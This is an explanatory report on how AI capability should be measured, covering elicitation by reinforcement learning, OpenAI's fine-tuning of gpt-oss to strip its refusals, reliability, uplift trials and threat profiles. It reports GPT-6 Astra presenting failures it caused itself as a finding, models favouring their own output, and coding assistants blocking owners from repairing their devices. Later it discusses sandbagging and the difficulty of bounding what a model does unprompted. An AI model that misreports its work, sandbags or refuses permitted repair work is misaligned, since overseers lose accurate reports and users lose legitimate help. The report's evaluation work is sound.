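*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) suggests that whether fine-tuning brings out an ability or teaches a new one depends on the task. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent has to look up who directed the film and then search for that person. An agent that can search only once can't do this, however many times it tries.

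Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model to use a search tool, once by reinforcement learning on 200 problems and once on demonstrations for the same problems. They counted how many of 100 test problems of each kind the model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of searching per attempt.

| Kind of problem | Before training | After reinforcement learning | After demonstrations |
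|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, no search | 84 | 84 | 89 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 86 | 85 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 81 | 73 |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning teaches agents new capabilities on tasks with dependent steps, but the numbers are too small to support this firmly. On those tasks, the trained model solved five problems that it hadn't solved before training and failed one that it had. If training had made no difference, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. In mathematics, which the training didn't cover, the model gained three problems and lost three. Luck clearly affects which problems count as solved, because a problem that a model solves on 1% of attempts will go unsolved in 64 attempts more than half the time.

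The contrast with demonstrations is stronger. On the dependent searches, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved nine problems that the model trained on demonstrations missed, while the reverse happened only once. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time.

Zhai and colleagues also report that reinforcement learning shifted the agent towards strategies it already used, and mainly improved how it combined the information it found. They count this as a new capability because the agent solved more problems, but others could reasonably call it elicitation.

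#### Combining old skills

Artificial tasks allow a cleaner test because researchers can control what the model learned in pre-training. *RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* describes a network that first learned basic steps for rewriting strings of symbols and then received rewards only for correct final answers. The network then solved new problems that the pre-trained version rarely solved, even when given far more attempts. Yuan, Chen and colleagues likewise conclude in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* that models can acquire new skills in reinforcement learning by combining old ones.

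Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and use arrangements of operations they had not seen in training. They learned arrangements that split the work evenly before they learned those with a long chain of dependent steps, and some of the long chains remained difficult.

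In *OMEGA* (2025), a test of mathematical generalisation, reinforcement learning improved individual skills, in one case raising accuracy from 6% to 22%, but the gains did not reliably carry over to problems that combined those skills. For example, accuracy did not improve on problems that combined greatest common divisors with the roots of polynomials. On problems that required a new kind of strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

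Reinforcement learning can sometimes teach a model to combine skills in ways that repeated sampling would rarely find. *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) notes that it remains unclear how far models can learn completely new skills this way.

Part of the dispute is about the budget, B. If B allows 1,024 attempts and the user can recognise a right answer, a base model may have as much latent capability as its trained version, or more, but the trained version is clearly better when B allows only one attempt. Someone breaking into a live network may get only a few tries, so an increase in reliability from 1% to 50% matters as much to them as a new skill would. Most of the published experiments used models with no more than 32 billion parameters, so they are limited evidence about the largest models.

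### OpenAI's test of its open-weight model

Anyone can fine-tune a model whose weights are public, so testing only the released version would miss much of what the model could do after further training. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a test OpenAI ran before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss. OpenAI fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, assuming an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Those assumptions set this report's limits E and B.

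Fine-tuning almost eliminated refusals without reducing the model's general abilities. Its biology scores rose substantially, partly because it had stopped refusing. The released version had scored zero on one test solely because it refused to answer. The fine-tuned model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model from the same year, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests. In tests run with an outside organisation, it did about as well as o3 on average.

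The hacking results barely changed. On the hardest individual challenges the improvement was within the margin of error, and in simulated networks no model tested completed any task without hints. The original model had never refused these tasks, so there were no refusals to remove, and it had already been trained extensively as an agent. Most of its remaining failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or abandoning a promising approach too early.

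Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve 75% of them. A well-funded attacker might be able to make that many attempts when searching public code for flaws, but probably not when attacking a live system.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the fine-tuned model did not reach "High" capability, the level at which OpenAI expects a model to add significantly to existing risks of severe harm. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss.

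The comparison probably overstates how capable gpt-oss is relative to other open-weight models, because OpenAI did not fine-tune those models in the same way. The release is therefore more likely to have added little to what attackers could already get. However, Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level even if each is only slightly more capable than the last.

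The results are a lower bound on latent capability, despite the "worst-case" in the paper's title. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had limited training data and used simple scaffolds, and that better data and scaffolds might have produced higher scores.

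## Reliability, users and results in practice

A system that can do a task may still fail to give its user the right result. It may make a mistake during a long job, or answer correctly on one try and wrongly on the next. Its safeguards may block the request. The user may ask badly, or follow wrong advice without noticing the error. Tests like OpenAI's leave out most of these problems because they are designed to find the best result a skilled team can get.

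### Small errors in long tasks

Suppose that a task has 50 steps, that a system gets each step right 98% of the time, and that one wrong step spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the chance of finishing the task correctly is

0.98^50 ≈ 36%.

If a task has 50 steps, any error makes it fail, and errors are independent, a system that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete the task 36% of the time. Raising per-step accuracy to 99% raises the completion rate to 61%, and 99.9% raises it to 95%. An improvement of one percentage point, which looks trivial on a benchmark of single steps, can therefore turn a system that usually fails at long tasks into one that usually succeeds.

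The outcome also depends on what the user can check and on how much reliability the user needs.

| What the user does | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Accepts the first attempt without being able to judge it | 36% |
| Checks finished work and tries up to five times | 90% |
| Checks every step and repeats a wrong one once | 98% |
| Checks nothing and needs five good results in a row | 0.6% |

The 90% comes from the formula for repeated attempts, 1 − (1 − 0.364)^5. Checking every step works even better, because a step then spoils the result only if the system gets it wrong twice, which happens 0.04% of the time. It also takes fewer steps, about 51 on average, whereas checking only finished work takes about two and a half full attempts. A user who can't tell which result is good still has only a 36% chance after five attempts.

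The effective capability of the same weights therefore varies from user to user. A programmer with good automated tests may succeed nine times out of ten with a system, while a beginner using the same system fails most of the time.

In real tasks, many mistakes are harmless, and agents notice and fix some of the others. If the system in the example fixed half of its errors, it would finish 61% of tasks without any help. But five attempts help much less if the system makes the same mistake each time.

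### Ceiling and floor

A system's pass@k, its chance of at least one success in k attempts, is also called its ceiling. Its floor, which researchers write as pass^k, is the chance that all k attempts succeed. For independent attempts with success rate p, the floor is p^k. The system in the example has a ceiling of 90% and a floor of 0.6% over five attempts.

Benchmarks usually report single-try accuracy or the ceiling. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test that Google researchers published in November, also measures the floor. It has 544 questions that most people find easy, many of them about pictures. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of an image have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

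*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the exam's questions come in 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout. To do well on the strictest measure, a model has to be consistently right across both repeated tries and variations.

The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, and their ceiling over four tries was 100%. On the strictest measure they averaged 85.8%, and the best of them, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%.

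The gap between ceiling and floor was much larger for weaker models. Among 12 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the ceiling ranged from 98.5% to 100%, while the floor ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Measuring only the ceiling would have made these models look almost equal.

Part of the drop for the best models is arithmetic. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors falling at random, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The lower score reflects the same error rate rather than a separate weakness, but it is closer to what matters to a company that wants to run the model without checking its answers.

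The test probably exaggerates how often current models fail at easy questions. When Kelly and colleagues wrote the original questions in May and June 2026, they kept a question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. They also looked for questions on which a failure would seem absurd. The models also had no tools, and a product that can run code or enlarge part of an image might avoid some of the mistakes.

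More test-time compute only partly solves the problem. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning improved results on visual perception much less than on text and symbols.

The business-school professor Ethan Mollick came to a more favourable view after using Claude Fable 5.2 before its release. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he still finds the model well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but writes that its unevenness is "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations". The two accounts are compatible, because an error rate of 2% to 4% on questions chosen to cause trouble may be hard to notice in ordinary use, and the remaining weaknesses may lie in work that is harder to grade.

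### Whole pieces of work

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested six models on 11 tasks based on its own staff's work, including graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools and planning experiments. Each model received a workspace, a Google account and roughly the background information a new employee would get, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. The models had one attempt at each task and no human help.

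In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, each meeting 65% of the criteria Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Hong, Burnham and Bye still count every task as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised all of the work if a person had submitted it.

The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token budget so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It had under-elicited the models it was testing, but it presented these failures as a key finding about what those models could do.

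Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models and graded the results by hand. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of the six models met the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre.

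On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to identify the most important findings. Hong also found that they preferred their own output to better work by people. A model with that bias gains little from making five attempts and choosing its favourite, so the improvement from 36% to 90% in the earlier example would need a human judge.

The test's rules make AI look less useful than it might be in an office. A colleague normally comments on a draft, and a draft that meets 82% of the criteria could save a lot of time for someone who can fix the rest. Epoch also drops tasks once AI can do them. It removed a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 produced an acceptable chart on the first try most of the time, and it now partly automates that step in its own work. Because the easiest tasks are removed, models will keep failing tasks on the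 test even as they do more of the job.

Scores can also overstate a model's progress. Hong, Burnham and Bye point out that a score of 65% doesn't put a model 65% of the way to automating a task, since the criteria it meets may be the easy ones. With one attempt at each of 11 tasks, luck also affects the average considerably.

The Remote Labor Index applies a similar standard to freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare each AI system's work with that of a paid professional. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives as its main result the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. Import AI (2026) reports that the best result rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Fable 5 scored 16.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%. These rates were low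 for models that did very well on many benchmarks, but they were rising quickly.

### Refusals and weaker substitutes

A user may also get less than a system can do because its developer withholds some of its capability. *Claude and Codex refusals reshape who can repair devices* (Linford, 2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex began blocking people who tried to reverse-engineer devices they owned. Reverse engineering is working out how a product functions by taking it apart or studying its software. Hackers do this to break into computer systems, but people also do it to repair their devices. For the owners who were blocked, effective capability at the task fell to roughly zero, however good the models were at it.

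A safeguard can also pass the request to another model. Anthropic said that some sensitive requests to Fable 5 might fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, according to ProPakistani. The response then comes from different weights, so the safeguard has changed w as well as e in P(w, e, b). An evaluator who doesn't notice the switch could record Opus 4.8's score as Fable 5's.

Some customers face fewer of these restrictions. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 to the public in November but reserved what Linford (2026), in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*, calls its "unguarded Mythos twin" for vetted groups. Effective capability therefore needs a separate figure for each group of customers on tasks that the safeguards affect.

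### Measuring the user as well as the model

An uplift study measures how much an AI system helps people perform tasks. Researchers randomly assign participants to work with or without the system. Both groups attempt the same tasks, and the difference in their results is the uplift. The comparison group is essential because people can learn a great deal from search engines, textbooks and videos. Without it, if half of the AI users succeeded, researchers couldn't tell whether the AI had contributed a lot or nothing.

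*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17% on biology tasks done entirely at a computer. That is about a 3.4-fold increase. The study describes it as 4.16 times the accuracy, but that number is a ratio of odds.

The exception was one set of questions on which novices without AI scored 0.58 and those with it scored 0.53. The researchers had given both groups the standard scientific paper on the subject, which they suspect turned a search for information into a reading exercise. If they are right, the size of the uplift depends heavily on what information the comparison group already has.

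### The Active Site trial

Helping someone do physical work is harder. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind, which the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone, with harmless materials, on five tasks that together resembled producing a virus.

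The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet with the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Everyone had four hours of training in using language models before the assignment, and then up to 39 four-hour sessions in the laboratory. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group each participant was in. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, so these didn't affect the outcome.

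The main measure was completion of a core sequence of three tasks, which four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) achieved. The ratio of these rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI having cut the success rate to about a quarter or having more than doubled it.

So few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its finding of "no significant difference" is therefore weak evidence that there was no difference. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and outside forecasters had expected 12% and 27%.

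Other measures slightly favoured the AI group. It had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks, and the largest difference was 68.8% against 55.3% on one of the more basic tasks. The researchers also tracked how many people reached each of 22 intermediate stages, and the number was higher in the AI group for 21 of them.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues then combined the data from all five tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI would raise the success rate on a typical task of this kind about 1.4-fold (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that the effect was positive. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had completed the tasks, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered in advance, but it suggests that the average benefit was modest.

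People in the AI group often had trouble getting good answers. They got usable step-by-step instructions for some procedures, but the models often made mistakes on a task that required detailed analysis. Many novices didn't know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask a useful follow-up question. Two fifths of them never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret images. On the one task with enough successes to analyse, those who used the models more did no better than those who used them less.

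Over the eight weeks, the AI users came to think that the models were helping them less, while people in the internet group became more convinced that AI would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as their most useful resource.

The trial is good evidence about effective capability for one group of users in the summer of 2025. With a few hours of training and no filters, novices probably got some help from the best models, and a very large average benefit on individual tasks is unlikely. The trial is much weaker evidence about latent capability, because the models received only the prompts that novices thought of, without an expert's questions, specialised software or a scaffold to check the answers. For this reason, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues warn against treating the results as a worst-case estimate.

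The trial also didn't cover everything a real project would involve. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, which made their work easier. But they couldn't study the tasks outside the sessions or ask another person for help, as a determined group could.

### Was it the hands or the advice?

Some readers thought the trial confirmed that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't easily learn from text. If so, better models might not help novices much. Others thought the models of 2025 weren't good enough.

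*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) used the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models to look for an answer. The study, a joint project of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the research institute RAND, was published in November. It examined a planning step that participants could do entirely at a computer before starting the physical part of one task.

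Sixty people in the AI group got as far as requesting materials, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. Only 12 went on to complete the task, so it looked as though nearly everyone had a good plan and most then failed in the lab.

But many of the 56 had requested several options, only some of which were right. The notebooks showed that 27 of the 60 used a wrong combination in their last attempt and another four used the wrong method. That left 29 people whose plans could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, so the success rate at the physical stage could have been as high as 41%, compared with 21% on the original count.

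In the conversations, the models had often given wrong advice about this step. A novice who can't judge a plan has to accept whatever the system produces, like the user in the first row of the table above. Here the error came early, and careful work afterwards couldn't repair it.

The new count weakens the argument that a lack of manual skill explains most of the failures. But the 41% doesn't prove that the other participants would have done equally well with a correct plan, because people who got the planning right may also have been more careful or more skilled in the laboratory. The count also covers only one task and only the AI group, so it doesn't provide a new estimate of uplift.

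Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written prompts much better. Both changes should help novices most, because they write the worst prompts and are the least able to catch errors. For novices, effective capability may have risen faster than the best performance an expert could get.

That remains a prediction until someone runs another trial. Correct advice in a test of old prompts doesn't show how many people would follow it successfully, and some of the manual difficulties would remain. Still, the 5.2% comes from models that are more than a year old, so it may not reflect what current AI can do for a novice.

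Uplift studies generally lag behind the newest models. The Active Site trial took eight weeks in the laboratory and was published six months after it ended, by which time the developers of the models it tested had released newer ones. It is also becoming harder to define a comparison group. The researchers had to block AI summaries in search engines to give that group an internet without AI, and four of its 76 members still reported occasionally using AI tools to help with the study. Future trials may have to compare new models with older ones, which would measure the added risk of a release but not the total effect of AI.

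## What a claim of dangerous capability should specify

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss and the Active Site trial both examined the risk that AI could help someone cause a biological disaster, but they measured different things. OpenAI gave its own researchers the model's weights and a large computing budget, while Active Site gave novices chat access to AI and a laboratory to work in. The same model could look alarming in one study and harmless in the other, and both results could be correct. Anyone who says that a model is or isn't dangerous therefore has to specify who would use it and what they could do with it.

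### Why a failure proves less than a success

A success shows that a model has an ability, provided it didn't cheat, while a failure may only reflect a weak setup. The reason is clear in the notation of the first section, with r as the success rate that counts as being able to do the task:

- "The model can do it" means that P(w, e, b) ≥ r for at least one elicitation e in E and one budget b up to B.
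- "The model can't do it" means that P(w, e, b) < r for every e in E and every b up to B.

A single successful setup proves that a system has a dangerous capability. To prove that the system lacks it, evaluators would have to try every setup in E and fail with each one, and in practice they never try them all.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of memory errors in programs on the benchmark CyberSecEval 2. With a new scaffold called Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% of them in one attempt and all of them in several attempts. An evaluator who relied on the first result would have wrongly ruled out an ability that the model already had.

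Barnett and Thiergart conclude that behavioural tests cannot set an upper limit on what a model can do. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is slightly more hopeful, describing current tests as "not yet sufficient" to rule out a given harmful capability. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites Anthropic's admission in February 2026 that, even after extensive testing, it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction.

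A failure is still evidence, and how strong it is depends on the test. Imagine that an evaluator thinks a model is as likely as not to have some ability, and that the test would reveal the ability 60% of the time if it were there. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability anyway is

(0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5) ≈ 29%.

If a test would reveal the ability 95% of the time, the chance falls to about 5%. But evaluators rarely know how likely their test is to reveal an ability. Experiments with password-locked models give some idea, but only for abilities that researchers hid on purpose.

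A model's success on a test shows that it can do the tested task, but a claim that it can do the harmful task needs separate evidence. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, points out that naming the capital of Laos from memory is harder than picking it from a list that also includes London, Paris and Rome. Similarly, a model that finds errors researchers planted in published laboratory protocols may not be able to help someone whose experiment has failed.

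Concluding from a failed test that a model lacks a dangerous capability also requires evidence. In *Declare and Justify* (2024), Barnett and Thiergart observe that failing a test task is reassuring only if anyone who could do the harmful task could also do the test task. For example, a model may fail a test that requires writing an attack program from scratch and still be useful to a criminal who can adapt an existing program.

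### When testing can put a limit on risk

The research organisation Redwood Research has tried to work out when failures in a test do justify a limit. In Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, the purpose of a capability evaluation is to produce a number at least as high as any score the model will reach on some measure of harm in a particular deployment. This takes four steps:

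1. Choose a measure of harm, such as the number of backdoors (hidden ways in) that a model inserts into a company's code each month.
2. Build a proxy task that resembles the harmful work or contains easier parts of it.
3. Elicit the best performance on the proxy task that the model might show in the deployment.
4. Extrapolate from the proxy task to the original measure of harm.

Redwood distinguishes between estimating an upper limit on what people could do with a model and estimating one on what the model might do unprompted. To estimate the limit for people, the developer hires a red team to play the attackers. The result is a valid limit if the red team is at least as good as the real attackers. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors, who probably outnumber the terrorists likely to act alone and are probably more skilled. If someone publishes a better scaffold, both sides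 can read about it, so the red team keeps its advantage. Assessing this kind of limit mostly means comparing the two sides' labour and skill.

It's harder to put an upper limit on what a model might do unprompted, because testers have no human attacker to compare themselves with. The model may also work best in ways that people wouldn't think to try. Redwood notes that AI agents on one set of research tasks checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so training the agents to imitate people could make them look less capable than they are. The model might also be sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). Barnett and Thiergart think that testers would have to get close to the true limit of a model's abilities to assess this risk, and see no current way for testers to show that they have.

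Redwood's argument applies only to a fixed deployment, in which the model and its surroundings stay the same. No red team can stand in for everyone who will ever work on improving AI. If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can treat a changing deployment as a series of fixed periods and repeat the tests as methods improve. This works only while the servers stay secure and the developer can restrict the model when a test goes badly.

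Barnett and Thiergart's position is closer to this than it may seem. They deny that a test can show what a model could never do, but accept that evaluators could in principle assess misuse if they were better than the attackers at getting results from the model. They doubt that current evaluators meet this condition, especially against governments, whose abilities are partly secret. It is therefore easier to support the claim that a particular kind of group couldn't do something dangerous with a model than the claim that nobody could.

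### Three candidates for "the" capability

The choice of measure can greatly change the answer. Here are invented success rates for one model on one task, breaking into a medium-sized company's network.

| Who tries, and with what | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A leading AI laboratory with the weights, every known method and $10 million | 70% |
| Four criminals with the weights, $20,000 and a month | 40% |
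| The same four criminals using the public product, with its safeguards | 8% |
| The same four criminals without this model | 5% |

The 70% is a latent ceiling, the 40% is what a reference actor could reach with the weights, and the 8% is what the deployed system does for the same people.

#### The latent ceiling

The best reason to use the latent ceiling is that products and attackers change more easily than weights. A developer can't know who will get hold of a model or what they will do to it, and a filter that works today may later be removed. A high ceiling is a warning about all these possibilities. It is also the natural measure for harm that a model might do by itself, since no human attacker's skill limits the result.

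One objection is the triviality problem, that there is no useful ceiling without limits on methods. Even a sensible ceiling may be a poor guide to likely harm if only a few organisations could reach it. Barnett and Thiergart add that very capable attackers may find it easier to act directly than to spend heavily on getting help from an AI system. They expect this to change if AI exceeds human ability or makes attacks possible on a new scale.

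One reply is to set the cutoff at the point where an attacker would no longer need the model, as OpenAI did in its test of gpt-oss. This is sensible, because a group that can build its own model gains little from someone else's. But the ceiling is still hard to measure. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that further pre-training, for example on the hazardous documents that OpenAI had removed from the training data, might have added more capability than their methods did.

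#### What a reference actor could reach

A claim of dangerous capability should name a reference actor, because most of the harms people worry about require someone to carry them out, and the same model can be nearly useless to one person and decisive for another. An expert may need little help, and a beginner may be unable to follow good advice. Naming the actor also gives evaluators a basis for their choices. For example, if the actor can make only five attempts, evaluators should measure the success rate over five attempts rather than 100.

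Many companies describe their imagined attackers too vaguely. Zhang looked for descriptions of attackers in the published safety policies of 12 AI developers. Magic, which builds AI for programming, was unusually precise about hacking. It described a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Other policies used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without explaining them, and those of Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia didn't describe an attacker.

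Zhang proposes describing every actor by the same six attributes, each divided into levels:

- **Technical sophistication** runs from typing prompts, through running a model and building software around it, to changing its weights and inventing new methods.
- **Knowledge of the field** is what the actor knows about biology or hacking, for instance, before using AI.
- **Organisation** runs from one person or a small cluster to an institution with more than 100 members.
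- **Infrastructure** covers equipment and access, from public resources to large private facilities.
- **Money** runs from under $1,000 to over $10 million.
- **Time** runs from less than a day to more than six months.

The attributes can vary independently. A small extremist cell might have little money or equipment but know its subject well and be willing to work for a year. The four criminals in the example are at Zhang's second level for money, and OpenAI's imagined attacker, with a computing budget in the millions, is at the fourth.

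Each profile sets its own E and B. Specifying these is enough for a skilled actor, who will probably find something close to the best setup available. A novice won't, so a claim about novices should give the success rate they actually achieve, which an uplift trial measures.

A claim of dangerous capability should specify the actor, even though real attackers don't match the profile, because an evaluator who doesn't choose an actor still makes assumptions about skill, money and time when designing the test. Real attackers learn, hire people and copy each other. There may also be many of them. If 200 groups each have an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%, though each group looks harmless on its own. These are good reasons to test several profiles and estimate how many people fit each one.

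#### What the deployed system does

Engineers usually judge a product's safety in the setting where people will use it. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home, it may have to touch frail people who move unpredictably, so the force it can use must be limited. In a factory, the people most at risk may be maintenance workers, who need a reliable way to switch off its autonomy. Because the risks differ, no single safety test of the robot would cover both settings.

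Snover's *AI Safety Is a Category Error* makes the same point with an application that can only output "HotDog" or "Not HotDog". This application can't do much harm however capable the model inside it is, so anyone deciding whether to allow it would waste time by measuring the latent capability of the model's weights.

The objection is that a general-purpose AI product has no single place of use, and its output is far less restricted than a choice between two labels. McDermid and colleagues describe how hard it is to analyse even an electric motor for cars without knowing how many motors the car will have and where they will go. A model with access to a command line has far more possible uses. An attacker may also get past the safeguards, in which case the safety of the intended product no longer matters.

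A developer can respond by having people try to break the product, and by testing it again after every important change. This works for a service the developer controls, but not for weights that someone else has, because the system that would need testing may not exist yet.

### Is safety a property of models?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, that safety is not a property of the model, with a few exceptions. Their argument is mainly about misuse. An email that asks someone to open an attachment before a deadline may be an ordinary message or part of a fraud. The harmful part is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. A model that was guaranteed never to write fraudulent emails would have to refuse to write any emails.

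Narayanan and Kapoor think biological weapons raise the same problem, since most of the questions a terrorist would ask are general questions about biology. Disinformation does too, because a campaign can use true statements in a misleading context. They cite research in which true but misleading posts increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false ones did. They make an exception for output that is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children.

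Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor conclude that most defences against misuse belong outside the model, where attackers try to use its output. Email scanners, for example, can stop fraudulent messages whether a person or a machine wrote them. Red teams should then look for early signs of what attackers will soon be able to do, instead of asking whether a model can be misused, because any model can be.

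Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replies that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or its surroundings. He objects to blanket statements that rule out either. The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, since Narayanan and Kapoor don't think training models to refuse is useless.

This argument is strongest when the model supplies one harmless-looking piece of a larger plan, and weaker when an agent carries out the plan. An agent that searches a network for flaws, breaks in and copies files has much more evidence of the plan than a model that writes a single email. But it still may not know whether the network's owner has given permission, because companies pay security testers to do the same things.

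O'Keefe's position fits open-weight models better. Anyone who has the weights can remove any filter around them, so the developer can only build protection into the model itself. That protection may be weak. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of several kinds of biological data in gpt-oss's pre-training, yet Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as they would have expected without the reduction.

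Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is also consistent with measuring latent capability. A model's surroundings affect whether it will cause harm, but not what its weights can do under stated methods and a stated budget. *FUSE* (2026), a framework for testing dangerous capabilities, makes this distinction. It defines dangerous capability as a model's ability to help an attacker who can only send it text and read the replies, and treats actual harm as a separate question about users, filters and deployment. That definition suits a chatbot but is too narrow for open weights, because an attacker can also retrain the model.

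### One model, four decisions

The developer of the model in the table may have to decide whether to publish the weights, whether to offer access through its own servers, how well to guard against theft and how to use the model internally. Each decision gives different people access, so each needs a different measure of capability.

| Decision | Who gets access | Can the developer undo it? | Most relevant measure |
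|---|---|---|---|
| Publish the weights | Anyone, for good | No | Latent ceiling, including likely later methods |
| Offer access through servers | Customers, within limits | Largely | What reference actors can get despite the safeguards |
| Protect the weights from theft | Capable thieves and whoever they supply | No, once the weights are gone | What those people could reach with the weights |
| Use the model internally | Staff and other AI systems | Only partly | What the internal system does, including unprompted |

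**Publishing the weights.** The 8% is irrelevant to this decision because users can remove the safeguards. The 40% is a better starting point, but it may be too low even for the four criminals, because if an expert fine-tunes the model for hacking and posts the result, they can download it. A reference actor's methods therefore have to include other people's published work, which brings the relevant figure closer to the latent ceiling over time.

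*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends retesting the affected parts after any important change in a model's training, tools or release method. This is sensible before publication, but the developer cannot recall the weights if a later test gives a bad result. The developer can then only warn people, strengthen defences elsewhere and hold back the next model.

**Offering access through servers.** The 8% matters here, provided the red team has seriously tried to defeat the safeguards. The 40% also matters, as a rough guide to what the criminals could get if they found a reliable way around the safeguards. Access is reversible because the developer can change a filter, close accounts or withdraw the model, though any harm done before it notices the misuse is permanent. Narayanan and Kapoor note that misuse is easier to identify from the hundreds of requests an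 account has made than from each request as it arrives.

For protecting the weights from theft, the relevant actor is someone skilled enough to steal them, who is therefore likely to be better than the average customer at using them. Zhang describes five levels of attacker that the research organisation RAND uses for this problem. The second level is one person with good security skills, a few weeks and up to $10,000. The third is crime syndicates and insiders, the fourth is major state hacking organisations, and the fifth is those organisations' highest-priority operations.

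According to Google DeepMind's policy, as Zhang quotes it, the groups that would gain the most help from a model with weapons of mass destruction are unlikely to be capable of theft at RAND's third level. That is reasonable if thieves keep the weights to themselves. If they sell or publish them, the result is the same as an open-weight release, but without the preparation. Barnett and Thiergart also point out that theft can undermine an earlier safety test. Evaluators may have been confident because they could fine-tune the model and attackers couldn't, but a thief can fine-tune it too.

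**Internal use.** Developers often use a model themselves before the public can. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, for example, was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before its announcement. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), internal systems often have fewer safeguards and more access than public ones. They may be able to read the company's private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. A test of the public product would not cover these differences.

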